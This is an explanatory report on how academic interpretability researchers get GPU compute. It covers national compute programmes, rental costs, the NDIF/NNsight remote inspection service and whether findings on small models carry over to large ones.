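Companies have far more computing power than academic laboratories. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) compared the hardware used in 2,333 papers from the 2021 NeurIPS conference and found that groups with industry authors used hardware about five times as powerful as other groups did. Roughly 30% of the industry teams had better equipment than the best-equipped academic teams. Academic laboratories produced about 65% of the most compute-intensive models in the early 2010s, but only about 10% by the early 2020s.

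The gap between universities and companies is even larger in purchases than in papers. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI listed 384 H100s at Harvard, 600 at UT Austin and 300 at Princeton among the biggest academic purchases of 2023 and 2024. Meta said it would buy 350,000 H100s in the same week that Princeton announced its purchase.

Besiroglu and colleagues expected academics to respond by studying models that companies had trained and released, and the number of NeurIPS papers on Google's BERT family had already more than tripled between 2019 and 2021. They also argued that publicly funded computing should prioritize work that companies are likely to neglect, and listed the interpretability of large models first.

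Some surveys suggest that hardware isn't the main constraint. When CSET surveyed more than 400 AI researchers, more of them said their choice of projects was limited by talent than by computing power, and they rejected projects for lack of data more often than for lack of computing power. *Resource Democratization*, a later paper with more than 500 respondents, found the same pattern, with few differences between academia and industry. But both surveys covered AI research as a whole. Researchers also tend to plan projects that suit the machines they have, so someone who never considered inspecting a 671-billion-parameter model wouldn't report that hardware had prevented it. When Khandelwal and colleagues asked directly about satisfaction, 66% of respondents rated their cluster three out of five or lower.

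Citations don't closely follow hardware either. In Chen and colleagues' data for 2020 to 2023, the 20% of papers with the most powerful setups had 84 to 90% of all reported computing power but only 27 to 32% of citations. After controlling for topic and year, papers with ten times the computing power ranked 3.5 percentile points higher in citations. A researcher with four GPUs can evidently do work that others use, but the figures don't show whether that work could have been about a larger model.

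### Waiting for a whole node

Most university clusters run jobs from a queue. A researcher submits a script, and the scheduling software runs it when enough GPUs are free. This suits training, where one long job can run unattended. Inspection often takes repeated attempts, in which the researcher attaches a hook, looks at the activations, notices that they come from the wrong position and tries again. With queued jobs, the researcher has to wait for GPUs and reload the weights for each attempt, whereas an interactive session keeps the model in memory between attempts.

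One respondent told Khandelwal and colleagues that the wait could reach two or three days. Ten attempts with waits that long would take 20 to 30 days. Forty-one percent of respondents had no way to use several nodes together, so they could not run any model too large for a single server.

A researcher training a probe needs the cluster only for one successful job that saves the activations. Steering experiments are harder to fit into a single job, because the researcher usually decides what to try next after reading the model's answers.

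Duke University rations its best hardware. Its *H200 Partition* describes 70 H200 GPUs, and a faculty member has to request access to them. General users may use at most two for up to 24 hours. Two H200s have about 280 GB of memory, so a student could inspect Llama 3.1 70B at full precision, but would have to save results often because the scheduler cancels and requeues general users' jobs when higher-priority work arrives. The Leibniz Supercomputing Centre near Munich (LRZ) recommends interactive sessions for development and testing, and advises users to request as few GPUs as possible for a short time to avoid a long wait.

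### The UK's AI Research Resource

The UK's public AI Research Resource (AIRR) has a Gateway route for first-time users and small projects. According to *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, a page from the national research funder UKRI, the route provides up to 10,000 GPU-hours over three months on either Isambard-AI in Bristol or Zenith in Cambridge. A staff member gives each application a light review, and successful applicants can expect access about a month after applying. When there are too many good applications, UKRI allocates the hours partly at random and favours people who haven't used AIRR before. UKRI's list of suitable topics includes algorithms that can explain their decisions, so interpretability should qualify.

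Isambard-AI has 5,448 of Nvidia's GH200 chips, four to a node. Each chip combines a CPU with a GPU that has about 96 GB of memory. *Job scheduling*, from BriCS, the Bristol centre that runs the machine, describes a pool reserved for interactive work, where one user can hold up to four nodes, or 16 GPUs, for up to eight hours. BriCS counts time in these sessions at one and a half times the normal rate, so a full session uses 16 × 8 × 1.5 = 192 GPU-hours. A Gateway award covers 52 full sessions.

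Sixteen of these GPUs have 1,536 GB of memory in total, which is more than enough for a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits but 25 GB too little for Kimi K3.

Zenith can hold K3 on a single node. According to Cambridge RCS's *Zenith Quick Start Guide*, each node has eight AMD MI355X GPUs with 288 GB each (the last row of the table), and users can start interactive jobs with one command. The guide's example requests one GPU for ten minutes, and the guide doesn't specify how long a user may keep all eight. Zenith began early access in August 2026, and UKRI added it to the Gateway route on 15 October. If a researcher can get whole nodes, 10,000 GPU-hours would cover 1,250 hours on one. They would have to work with AMD's software, while most interpretability tools were written for Nvidia's.

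BriCS's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* lists two other routes. Rapid Access offers small and medium-sized organisations up to 20,000 GPU-hours, and AI Open Access offers 50,000 to 1.4 million. The larger awards go to projects in priority areas such as materials science, fusion and medical research, where a study of a language model's internals would fit less easily.

The government published its first evaluation of AIRR in November 2026. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that the consultants found enough capacity to meet demand in the period they studied, when 43 universities ran 414 projects on Isambard-AI and its then partner, Dawn, but also saw signs that demand was starting to reach the limits. The programme had grown well beyond those numbers by the time the evaluation was published. According to the University of Bristol's *Stories from a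 sovereign AI supercomputer*, Isambard-AI had about 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users in its first year, which exceeded the centre's expectations.

A second report, also described by Salmon, estimates that academics do just under a third of their computing on national facilities. The true share may be lower because, according to the report, users of those facilities were probably over-represented in its survey. Almost half of respondents used local or private clusters.

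### The United States

The National Science Foundation (NSF) shares supercomputers through a programme called ACCESS. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that ACCESS approves small requests quickly, reviews large ones competitively, and has served more than 2,000 institutions. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which began as a pilot in January 2024, supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years.

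Formal access to these national resources has not led to equal use. Researchers at R1 universities, the US category for the most research-intensive ones, made up about 71% of users between 2014 and 2023 and took roughly three-quarters of the computing time. Allen and Taufer suggest that one reason is the work involved, since faculty members with heavy teaching loads and no proposal staff have to write the application, plan the computing and administer the award themselves.

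Both programmes are changing. The award that funds ACCESS ends in 2027. In September 2026, the NSF gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center (2026) $35 million over five years to run an operations centre that will turn NAIRR into a permanent service. Granted AI's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent*, a post on a company's grants blog, describes a monthly allocation cycle, but the new centre is still working out the details.

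The newest machine is Nexus, which Georgia Tech (2026) opened to researchers nationwide in October with $20 million from the NSF. ACCESS allocates at least 90% of Nexus's capacity through peer review. Nexus has 464 GPUs. ACCESS's *GATech GPU cluster (Nexus)* lists 16 nodes with eight B200s each and 38 nodes with eight RTX Blackwell Pro GPUs each. A single B200 node can hold even the 8-bit version of Ergo, with nearly a quarter of its memory left over.

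The web portal may be Nexus's most useful feature for inspecting models. Georgia Tech advertises that the portal takes users from a first notebook (an interactive programming page) to a run over several nodes without a support request. ACCESS also lists an interactive interface, though it classes Nexus as a cluster for batch jobs. Nexus has only sixteen B200 nodes for the whole country, so a researcher who wants one to themselves for an afternoon will be competing with people who want several for a week.

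### Germany and India

The European Union pools some of its largest supercomputers through a joint body called EuroHPC, but researchers' access to computing also depends heavily on their own institution. *An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany* (2026) counted local clusters at 102 German institutions. At least one cluster was available at 55 of the 64 universities and at eight of the 38 universities of applied sciences, which concentrate on teaching and practical research. Ten clusters served only particular research groups, twelve required a peer-reviewed proposal and nine required just a simple request. The study sorts clusters by their number of CPU cores, so an institution with a cluster may not have GPUs that can hold a large model. Of the 14 academic systems in the world's top 500, five were built mainly around GPUs.

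Indian universities are further behind. In November 2026, Mint reported that a shortage of affordable computing power was pushing them to share hardware. MIT Bengaluru has eight GPUs for all its AI students and researchers. Cochin University of Science and Technology has 24 A100s and lets researchers from other institutions use them for a fee. IIT Kanpur plans a facility costing 200 crore (2 billion) rupees. An H100 sells in India for 2.55 to 5 million rupees, so the whole budget would buy 400 to 780 of them.

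The government's IndiaAI Mission also offers subsidised GPUs to researchers, students and start-ups. Ram Kumar Kakani, the vice-chancellor of RV University in Bengaluru, told Mint that academia's share of this computing time had been very small. He proposed attaching a fixed number of GPU-hours to every research grant, which would spare researchers a second application.

### What renting costs

Renting hardware avoids both the queue and the application form, but few academics do it. Khandelwal and colleagues found that 85% of their survey respondents had no budget for cloud computing, which they attribute to owning being cheaper. In 2024, a machine with eight 80 GB A100s cost less than $200,000, while reserving a similar one from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000.

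That comparison assumes the machine is always in use. Hyperstack's price for Kimi K3 implies a rate of $2 per H100-hour. At that rate, $200,000 rents an eight-GPU node for 12,500 hours, or about 17 months of continuous use. A group that needs a node for one full day each week would take ten years to use those hours. Interpretability work often comes in short bursts, so renting can make sense even where buying is cheaper per hour.

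The table uses the same $2 rate for machines of different sizes. Other companies charge more or less, and a group of connected nodes may have a minimum booking.

| Machine | Per hour | Eight-hour day | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 | $2 | $16 | $48 |
| Eight H100s | $16 | $128 | $384 |
| Sixteen H100s | $32 | $256 | $768 |
| Thirty-two H100s (enough for Kimi K3) | $64 | $512 | $1,536 |

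The weights of a model with 30 billion parameters take 60 GB at 16 bits, so a researcher can run a probe on it with one H100. Running 1,000 prompts of 100 tokens takes about 3,000 trillion multiplications, which would take about a minute at the speed Goodfire reached and perhaps ten minutes with slower, simpler software. The researcher spends the rest of the time installing software, debugging and choosing a layer. Renting the GPU for two working weeks of eight-hour days costs $160.

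A probe on a trillion-parameter model needs sixteen H100s, because eight would leave almost no free memory. At this rate, the vLLM-Lens test on Kimi K2.5 would have cost about $2.40. But researchers pay for all sixteen GPUs even when they are idle. Downloading 600 GB of weights at 200 MB per second takes 50 minutes, which adds $27. Two weeks of debugging on this machine would cost $2,560.

A researcher would spend much less by writing and testing the code on one GPU with a small model from the same family, and by putting the large model's weights on rented disk space in advance. Two weeks on one H100 and then one eight-hour day on sixteen cost $416, plus storage. The trillion-parameter project then costs two to three times as much as the smaller one, although the model has over thirty times as many parameters. This holds only for probes and similar methods, since collecting the activations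 to train an SAE takes far more GPU time.

### Researchers without a university post

Independent researchers can rent the same GPUs as anyone else, but most free computing time goes through institutions. UKRI describes the Gateway route as open to individual research, yet the project leader's contract with an eligible organisation must last longer than the project. Applicants also need an official work email address, not a Gmail one.

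Running a small company may be a way round this, but donated computing time can make up at most 70% of the total cost of a feasibility study by a business with few employees. If the GPU-hours were worth £7,000, the company would have to put in £3,000 of its own.

Company schemes have similar limits. According to Granted AI's *AI Compute Grants in 2026*, Nvidia's academic programme gives up to 30,000 H100-hours, up to eight workstation GPUs, or two small desktop computers. Its listed fields are robotics, autonomous vehicles, mobile networks and federated learning (training a model on data that stays on many separate devices), so an interpretability project would be a poor fit even if a professor applied. Microsoft offers credits for its cloud, but through NAIRR. India's subsidised GPUs are open to students and start-ups as well as academics. Private funders can be more flexible about an applicant's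 status. The Long-Term Future Fund, a charity that funds work on risks from advanced AI, has made grants to individuals, and a few hundred dollars of GPU time is small relative to its budget.

Researchers can also buy used or consumer hardware. At the 2024 prices that Khandelwal and colleagues give, four RTX 3090s with 96 GB of memory in total cost $5,200, while one A100 with 80 GB cost $19,000. The 3090s can hold a larger model, but they are slower and the researcher has to split the model across four cards. The same $5,200 would rent one H100 for 2,600 hours, or 325 eight-hour days. Buying makes more sense for someone who works on models of this size every day for more than a year or so, if electricity is cheap. Researchers who mostly study small models and occasionally need a large one would do better to rent, or to use a free remote service such as the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF)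 if it hosts the model they need.

Computing costs are hardly an obstacle to research on small models. Cheng and Zhang's two main patching experiments took about six hours in total, so at $2 an hour, repeating them would cost about $12.

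## Remote services that share one large model among many researchers

A remote inspection service keeps one copy of a large model loaded, and researchers send it short programs that run inside the model and return a few results. Rented GPUs cost just as much while a researcher is reading results or fixing a bug, but a shared service uses that time to run other people's experiments. Unlike a hosting company that sells text by the token, it gives users white-box access.

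The main example is the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which a team at Northeastern University runs with an NSF grant. Researchers write their experiments with NNsight, the team's open-source Python library. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes how the two work together. In the paper's tests, patching activations for a batch of 32 prompts in Llama 3.1 8B took a third of a second. A researcher who sends one such experiment every minute keeps the GPUs busy about 0.6% of the time, so one copy of the model could in principle serve more than 150 people at that pace.

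### A steering experiment on NDIF

Suppose a researcher wants to steer Llama 3.1 70B from Alabama towards California. They have eight prompts like "The capital of the state containing Los Angeles is", another eight about cities in Alabama, and the Birmingham prompt as a test. With NNsight, the whole experiment takes about ten lines:

```python
model = LanguageModel("meta-llama/Meta-Llama-3.1-70B")
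layer = model.model.layers[39]

with model.session(remote=True):
    with model.trace(california_prompts):
        california = layer.output[0][:, -1].mean(dim=0)
    with model.trace(alabama_prompts):
        alabama = layer.output[0][:, -1].mean(dim=0)
    with model.trace(birmingham_prompt):
        layer.output[0][:, -1] += 2 * (california - alabama)
        answer = model.lm_head.output[0, -1].argmax().save()
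```

The first line loads an outline of the model onto the researcher's laptop, with the names and shapes of its layers but none of the 140 GB of weights. NNsight collects the indented lines instead of letting Python run them one after another, and the setting `remote=True` makes it send them to NDIF.

The server runs the model on the California prompts. After the fortieth layer (index 39, because Python counts from zero), the researcher's code takes the residual stream at the last token of each prompt and averages the eight lists of numbers. It then does the same for the Alabama prompts. When the model processes the Birmingham prompt, the code adds twice the difference between the two averages to the residual stream at the last token, and layers 41 to 80 continue from the changed numbers.

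The last line picks the token with the highest score and marks it with `save()`. The server sends back only that token's position in the vocabulary, a whole number that the laptop turns into a word. If the word is Sacramento, or its first part, the steering worked. The server discards everything else, including the activations, the two averages and the steering vector.

If the researcher removes `remote=True`, the same code runs on their own hardware. They can debug the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B with a single GPU, then change the model name and layer number to run it on the 70B model. NNsight's guide warns about two easy mistakes. A researcher who forgets `save()` gets nothing back and has to run the experiment again. If they create a list on the laptop and fill it inside the block, the laptop's list stays empty because the server fills its own copy.

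### From intervention graph to running code

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues designed NNsight around what they call an intervention graph. A model's calculation is a graph in which arrows connect values to the operations that use them. An experiment is a second, much smaller graph, connected to the first by getters and setters. A getter carries a value from the model into the experiment, and a setter carries a value back. In the last step of the steering example, a getter carries the output of layer 40 to an addition in the experiment, and a setter carries the sum to layer 41.

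The combined graph must not contain a loop. An experiment can't use the output of layer 60 to change layer 40 in the same run, because layer 60 depends on layer 40. Instead, the researcher can save the value from one run and insert it in the next. Since the experiment's graph is separate from the model, a researcher can store it, send it to a colleague and run it on another machine, which makes an experiment on a very large model easier to reproduce.

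The first versions of NNsight built this graph by giving the researcher's code placeholders, or proxies, for values that the model had not yet computed, which made debugging awkward. NDIF released a preview of version 0.5 without proxies in June 2025. According to the guide, the software now compiles the researcher's lines into a function and runs it in a separate thread alongside the model. When the function needs an activation, it waits until the model reaches that layer and then receives the actual numbers, so ordinary `if` statements and `print` commands work. In place of the ban on loops, the code must now access layers in the order the model runs them. Code that reads layer 5 and then layer 2 fails, because layer 2 has already run.

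### How users share a model without affecting each other

Each run produces its own activations, so a vector that one researcher adds at layer 40 has no effect on the next person's run.

Editing the weights would affect everyone using the shared model, and NDIF doesn't give users direct access to the weights. Researchers can still simulate an edit by changing a layer's output to what the edited weights would have produced. For example, raising a weight from 0.08 to 0.10 adds 0.02 times the activation it multiplies to a weighted sum, and the researcher's code can add that amount instead.

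Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also describe how the server runs only operations on an approved list, which prevents one user's code from reaching another's experiment. They contrast this with Garçon, Anthropic's internal tool, which lets researchers run any code inside a model. Sharing a copy of the model between Garçon users would therefore be unsafe, so each user needs a separate one. NNsight's switch from graphs to compiled code probably makes the server's checks harder, since a program can do things that aren't on a list of known operations.

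### What the benchmarks measured

The ICLR 2025 paper on NNsight and NDIF first compares NNsight with other interpretability libraries on a researcher's own hardware, a node with four H100s. The task was activation patching on 32 sentences in which the model has to name the right one of two people. For Llama 3.1 8B, the results were:

| Library | Loading the model | Patching 32 prompts |
|---|---|---|
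| NNsight | 6.0 s | 0.34 s |
| baukit | 4.5 s | 0.35 s |
| pyvene | 5.7 s | 0.35 s |
| TransformerLens | 20.6 s | 0.33 s |

These libraries have almost identical patching times, so speed gives little reason to choose one over another. The difference was larger on an inference server, where the tests for *vLLM-Lens* found that the plugin collected activations 10.6 times as fast as version 0.6.3 of NNsight's vLLM mode, although a much faster version of that mode was in development.

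Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared running an experiment on a researcher's own node with sending it to NDIF, using Meta's OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Loading time grew almost in proportion to model size on the researcher's node but was negligible on NDIF, where the model was already loaded. Sending the request and receiving the results added a roughly constant delay, and the remote run was faster for models with about 3 billion parameters or more.

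In one test, NDIF and Petals were about equally fast at ordinary text processing, but NDIF was much faster at patching. Petals spreads a model's layers over volunteers' computers and sends the activations to the researcher's computer, which changes them and sends them back. For 32 prompts of 20 tokens, the residual stream of Llama 3.1 70B takes up about 10 MB. On the test's 60 MB/s network, moving it would take about 0.17 seconds each way for every layer the researcher changes.

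The benchmarks cover loading and running times for models up to 66 billion parameters. They don't measure how long a request waits when many people use the service, or how the service performs with a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, which NDIF has to split over several GPUs with tensor parallelism.

### The European pilot

NDIF's server software is public, so other institutions can run their own version. *eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany. The pilot ran from 12 May to 25 June 2025 as part of a master's programme, on a server with eight 48 GB RTX A6000 GPUs. The team chose 16 researchers in seven European countries from 29 applicants, partly based on whether their experiments would fit on the hardware.

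| Model | Parameters | GPUs reserved | Weights at 16 bits | GPU memory reserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 1 | 0.25 GB | 48 GB |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 8 billion | 2 | 16 GB | 96 GB |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 70.6 billion | 5 | 141 GB | 240 GB |

The software could not put two models on one GPU, so GPT-2 occupied a whole card even though its weights used less than 1% of the card's memory. Assuming 16-bit weights, the three models took up only about 41% of the server's GPU memory. The team had to find the right number of GPUs for each model by trial and error.

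Use grew slowly, then peaked in the last week at over 700 requests a day, about one every two minutes. The server handled most requests, but models sometimes froze, and some that the software had split across several GPUs crashed. Downloading activations took up to 30 minutes. Users wanted automatic retries after a lost connection and a way to train SAEs on the server. Activation patching and the logit lens, which don't require moving many activations, were among the most popular methods.

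Although participants had free access to a 70-billion-parameter model, they mostly used GPT-2 and the 8-billion-parameter model. Heithoff and colleagues don't explain why, but some experiments were probably easier to debug on a small model. Participants also asked for other small models, such as Qwen and Gemma 3, and for larger ones.

About half of those who gave feedback estimated that the service saved them 10 to 30% of their time, a third estimated 30 to 50%, and one person estimated more. If these groups include everyone who answered, that one person is about a sixth of the total, so only about six people answered. The paper reports that participation in the feedback was low.

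The team also tested the software on a supercomputer with AMD GPUs at Friedrich-Alexander University, where it hosted Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Switching from Nvidia to AMD needed only small changes. The bigger problem was that supercomputers allocate GPUs for a limited time, while a shared service has to keep its model loaded. National supercomputers therefore can't easily host such a service unless their operators set nodes aside for it.

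### What NDIF hosted in 2026

NDIF gets its GPUs from Delta, a supercomputer at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois. The original plan, described in NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*, was to use the center's newer DeltaAI machine. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*, from 2026, still names DeltaAI, but NDIF's own pages name Delta.

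In June 2026, NDIF's home page, *Cracking open AI's black box*, listed one node with eight H200s and six nodes with four A40s each. According to NCSA's *Delta*, an H200 has 141 GB of memory, so the H200 node has 1,128 GB. It is one of eight such nodes in Delta. The A40 nodes have 192 GB each. The home page labelled two models "hot", presumably meaning loaded and ready, and two "warm", presumably meaning they have to load first.

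| Model | Parameters | Status in June 2026 | Weights at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | hot | 16 GB |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | hot | 140 GB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | warm | 810 GB |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | warm | 1,342 GB |

The page doesn't list the number formats, but the hardware's memory limits the possibilities. At 16 bits, Llama 3.1 70B fits on one A40 node and the 405B model fits on the H200 node. DeepSeek R1 doesn't fit on the H200 node at 16 bits, so NDIF probably runs it in the 8-bit format that DeepSeek published, which takes roughly 690 GB. If the 405B model runs at 16 bits, the node can't hold both warm models at once, which may be why neither is permanently loaded.

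The largest model on the list, DeepSeek R1, had 671 billion parameters. The largest open-weight model at the time, DeepSeek V4-Pro, had 1.6 trillion, and Kimi K3 followed a month later with 2.8 trillion, more than four times as many as R1. Even in its published 4-bit format, K3 is about 430 GB too large for NDIF's H200 node. The 4-bit version of Ergo would fit with 500 GB to spare, but the 8-bit version is 42 GB too large.

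### Who can use it

The service is free, but NDIF's *The Fabric* says that the computing resources are for research and educational users with a US affiliation or a US collaborator, who register through CILogin, a login system that many universities share. A researcher in Nairobi or Berlin with no American partner can use the NNsight software but needs other GPUs to run it on. The eDIF team hopes to provide some of the missing access in Europe. It planned to keep the Ansbach server running for selected users and was negotiating for a group of H200 GPUs at Heilbronn University.

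According to NDIF's home page, more than 110 published papers have used NDIF or NNsight, and its online chat community has more than 1,200 members. NNsight also runs on a researcher's own hardware, so the number of papers doesn't show how many used the shared models. *NDIF*, a 2026 conference poster, mentions research on how models represent concepts in several languages, reason about people's beliefs and process sentences.

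People who don't write code can explore models as large as Llama 3.1 405B in a browser with Workbench, which NDIF opened for public testing in October 2025. In the eDIF survey, respondents were enthusiastic about such interfaces for students and people in other fields, though some worried that hiding the details would make results harder to reproduce.

### Can users choose the model?

At first, NDIF's users could study only the models its operators had loaded. In September 2025, NDIF announced that a future release would let users load any model from Hugging Face, and it invited applications for a trial. By April 2026, NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* was offering to deploy models on demand, including checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. This helps most with small and medium-sized models, because a model too large for the H200 node still needs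 more hardware, and loading a large model can displace one that someone else is using.

Researchers also have to use the operator's number format. Someone who finds a feature in an 8-bit DeepSeek R1 can be fairly confident that it also exists in a more precise copy, but would need to check a finding from a 4-bit copy more carefully. One advantage of a shared service is that groups using the same hosted copy study identical weights. Heithoff and colleagues planned to measure how quantisation and splitting a model over GPUs affect probes and causal tracing, which would help users judge how far to trust a compressed copy.

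### Why SAE training is a poor fit

A shared service works best when researchers have little data to download. At 60 MB/s, the 16 MB of activations for a thousand-prompt probe on Llama 3.1 70B download in less than a second, but the 16.4 TB needed to train a sparse autoencoder on a billion tokens would take more than three days.

Training an SAE on the server avoids the download. NNsight supports training loops, so this is possible in principle, and Heithoff and colleagues' users wanted to do it, but it would occupy GPUs that others are waiting for. Even at the speed Goodfire reached with Kimi K2 Thinking, collecting activations for a billion tokens would keep NDIF's only H200 node busy for about 20 hours. Using a published SAE is better where one exists, because a researcher can send its weights for a few chosen features with a request and get back only those features' values.

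### Queues and outages

Each model on NDIF has a queue, so a researcher who sends the 16,000 runs of a full patching sweep as separate requests may have to wait 16,000 times. The session in the steering example sends three runs as one request, so it waits only once, and each run can use values from the one before it without those values leaving the server. Researchers can also submit a request and collect the result later, which suits a fixed plan better than exploratory work, where the next step depends on the last result.

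The NDIF paper describes adding GPUs as demand grows and tracking each person's use to divide capacity fairly. Heithoff and colleagues plan quotas or reserved time slots. With either approach, researchers still depend on one operator. If NDIF's server fails before a paper deadline, a researcher who has used Llama 3.1 8B can run the same code on a single GPU, but someone studying the 405B model needs a machine with more than 810 GB of GPU memory.

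### Closed models

The same design could work for models whose weights are not public. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues encourage companies like OpenAI and Anthropic to run such a service on their own servers, keeping the weights secret and returning only the values that a researcher saves. They consider this technically feasible. Their system already prevents users from accessing the weights, but a company would also have to decide which activations to release.

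## Which models researchers study, and whether small models can stand in for large ones

In the European pilot of NDIF's software, researchers had free access to a 70-billion-parameter model but mostly worked on GPT-2 and an 8-billion-parameter model. Published interpretability research also favors small models, and lack of hardware only partly explains why. This preference matters less if findings about small models also hold for large ones.

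### The gap in 184 papers

In the paper that introduced NNsight, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues took 184 papers from a 2024 survey of interpretability research and looked up the MMLU score of the largest open-weight model each one studied. Guessing earns 25% on MMLU. When a model had no recorded score, they estimated one from its nearest neighbours. In 60.6% of the papers published since February 2023, the largest open-weight model scored under 40%. Only a small group of papers studied models that scored 70% or more.

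The list of papers ends in 2024, so these figures are out of date. They may also understate the gap at the time, because a paper that used GPT-2 for nearly all its work and a better model for a single check counts as a study of the better model.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suspect that engineering and infrastructure hold researchers back, since models of up to 70 billion parameters need GPUs like the A100 or H100 and larger ones are much harder to run. But that can't fully explain why researchers study models that score under 40%. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta released in April 2024, scores 66.5% and needs only 16 GB of memory at 16 bits. Researchers had fewer choices in 2023, but after that, those with one good consumer GPU could study a model that scored above 40% without buying new hardware.

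Newer counts measure different things. In the 258 papers CSET studied, most models had 7 to 70 billion parameters, but the sample included papers on fine-tuning and compression. *Modelpedia* (2026) catalogues findings about models from papers at ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference. Most of these findings rest on a single model and a single dataset, although a few cover as many as 19 models. Testing one model doesn't show whether a finding holds at other sizes.

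Some researchers explain why they study small models. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count the characters in a word, covers only models with 2 to 3 billion or 7 to 9 billion parameters to keep the experiments manageable. It leaves open whether much larger models behave the same way. According to *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025), the most detailed circuit analyses have used small models, often with only a few layers, and experiments on the largest open models cost too much for most academic laboratories. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still considered scaling cross-layer transcoders to frontier models intractable, because training them for a model with 9 billion parameters can already take thousands of GPU-hours.

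### Published tools by model size

Researchers also tend to pick models for which someone has already made tools. Neuronpedia lists 43 models, counting base and chat versions separately.

| Size | Models listed | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion parameters | 6 | GPT-2 Small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 3 270M |
| 1 to 9 billion | 20 | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B |
| 12 to 32 billion | 15 | gpt-oss-20b, Gemma 3 27B, Olmo 3 32B |
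| 70 billion | 1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
| Above 100 billion | 1 | DeepSeek V4-Flash |

Forty-one of the 43 listed models fit on one 80 GB GPU at 16 bits per weight. The site hosts several kinds of tools, so a listed model doesn't necessarily have SAEs. DeepSeek V4-Flash isn't named in any of the site's SAE releases.

The next table shows who made the published SAEs for some of the larger models.

| Release | Largest model covered | Maker |
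|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | 8 billion | Fudan University |
| gpt-oss SAEs | 20 billion | Andy Arditi |
| Gemma Scope 2 | 27 billion | Google DeepMind |
| Qwen Scope | 27 billion | Alibaba |
| Olmo 3 32B SAE | 32 billion | Bartosz Cywinski |
| Llama 3.3 70B SAE | 70 billion | Goodfire |
| DeepSeek R1 SAEs | 671 billion | Goodfire |

Companies made the broad SAE collections, and Goodfire made all the SAEs in the table for models above 32 billion parameters. It also trained the SAE for Kimi K2 Thinking. Fudan's team, the only university group in the table, covered models only up to 8 billion parameters. Neuronpedia credits the SAEs for gpt-oss and Olmo 3 32B to individual researchers.

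Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (2025) presents two SAEs for DeepSeek R1, one trained on general reasoning text and the other on mathematics. Because R1 is too large for most independent researchers to run, the company also published databases of the texts that activate each feature most strongly. Anyone with a laptop can read these texts and guess what a feature represents, but testing the guess requires changing the feature while running the full model.

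Some methods also need SAEs for more than one layer. *CircuitSteer* (2026), which steers a model at several layers at once, was tested only on models of up to 27 billion parameters because public multi-layer SAE collections stop at that size. A group that wanted to continue with Llama 3.3 70B would have to train its own SAEs. With 131,072 features per layer, 20 layers would produce 2.6 million features, and each would need a description. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) notes that researchers often pay for calls to proprietary models to write and score these descriptions, which adds to the cost of training and puts the work out of reach for some academic groups.

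### Why a small model may be enough

Many interpretability questions are about how a mechanism works, and researchers can answer them with a small model that has the mechanism. A small model can also be better for testing a method, because researchers may already know what the method should find. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* describes training cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. Earlier researchers had worked out the circuit for this task, so Goodfire could check whether the transcoders recovered it. Goodfire has run experiments on models thousands of times larger, so hardware limits did not force it to use GPT-2 Small.

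Small models also allow experiments that need many models. *Pando* (2026) used 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, each trained on 100,000 examples to make yes-or-no decisions by rules the researchers had chosen, such as approving a case if its risk score exceeds 70. Some copies gave honest reasons for their decisions and others gave false ones, so the researchers could test whether interpretability methods found the real rule. Training a 70-billion-parameter model the same way would take roughly 30 times as much arithmetic and many more GPUs for each copy. The researchers chose Gemma-2-2B partly because it already had published SAEs and circuit-tracing software.

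Small models have also become much more capable. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in August 2025 that models running on a single gaming GPU costing under $2,500, such as the RTX 5090, matched the best models in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. In Epoch's data, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B, released in July 2025, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% in December 2024. Tencent's Hunyuan 4B, with about 4 billion parameters, scored 61%, twice GPT-4's score in June 2023.

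The estimate has weaknesses as an argument for studying small models. Epoch AI notes that developers are more likely to optimise small open models for particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be somewhat longer. EXAONE takes about 64 GB at 16 bits, twice what an RTX 5090 holds, so anyone running it on that card is studying a quantised copy. A small model that matches last year's best on every test may still reach its answers differently.

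### The same analysis at several sizes

Repeating an analysis on models of different sizes is the direct way to find out whether results carry over, but the answer depends on what counts as carrying over. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) distinguishes five ways a component of one model can correspond to a component of another. The two may do the same job, appear at the same stage of training, sit in the same place, interact with other parts in the same way, or correspond to similar structures in the weights.

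Trott tested this on attention heads that attend to the previous token, in Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters. The non-profit EleutherAI trained these models for research. For each size, Trott compared models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting point for training. The heads emerged at very similar stages of training, but their positions in the model were less consistent.

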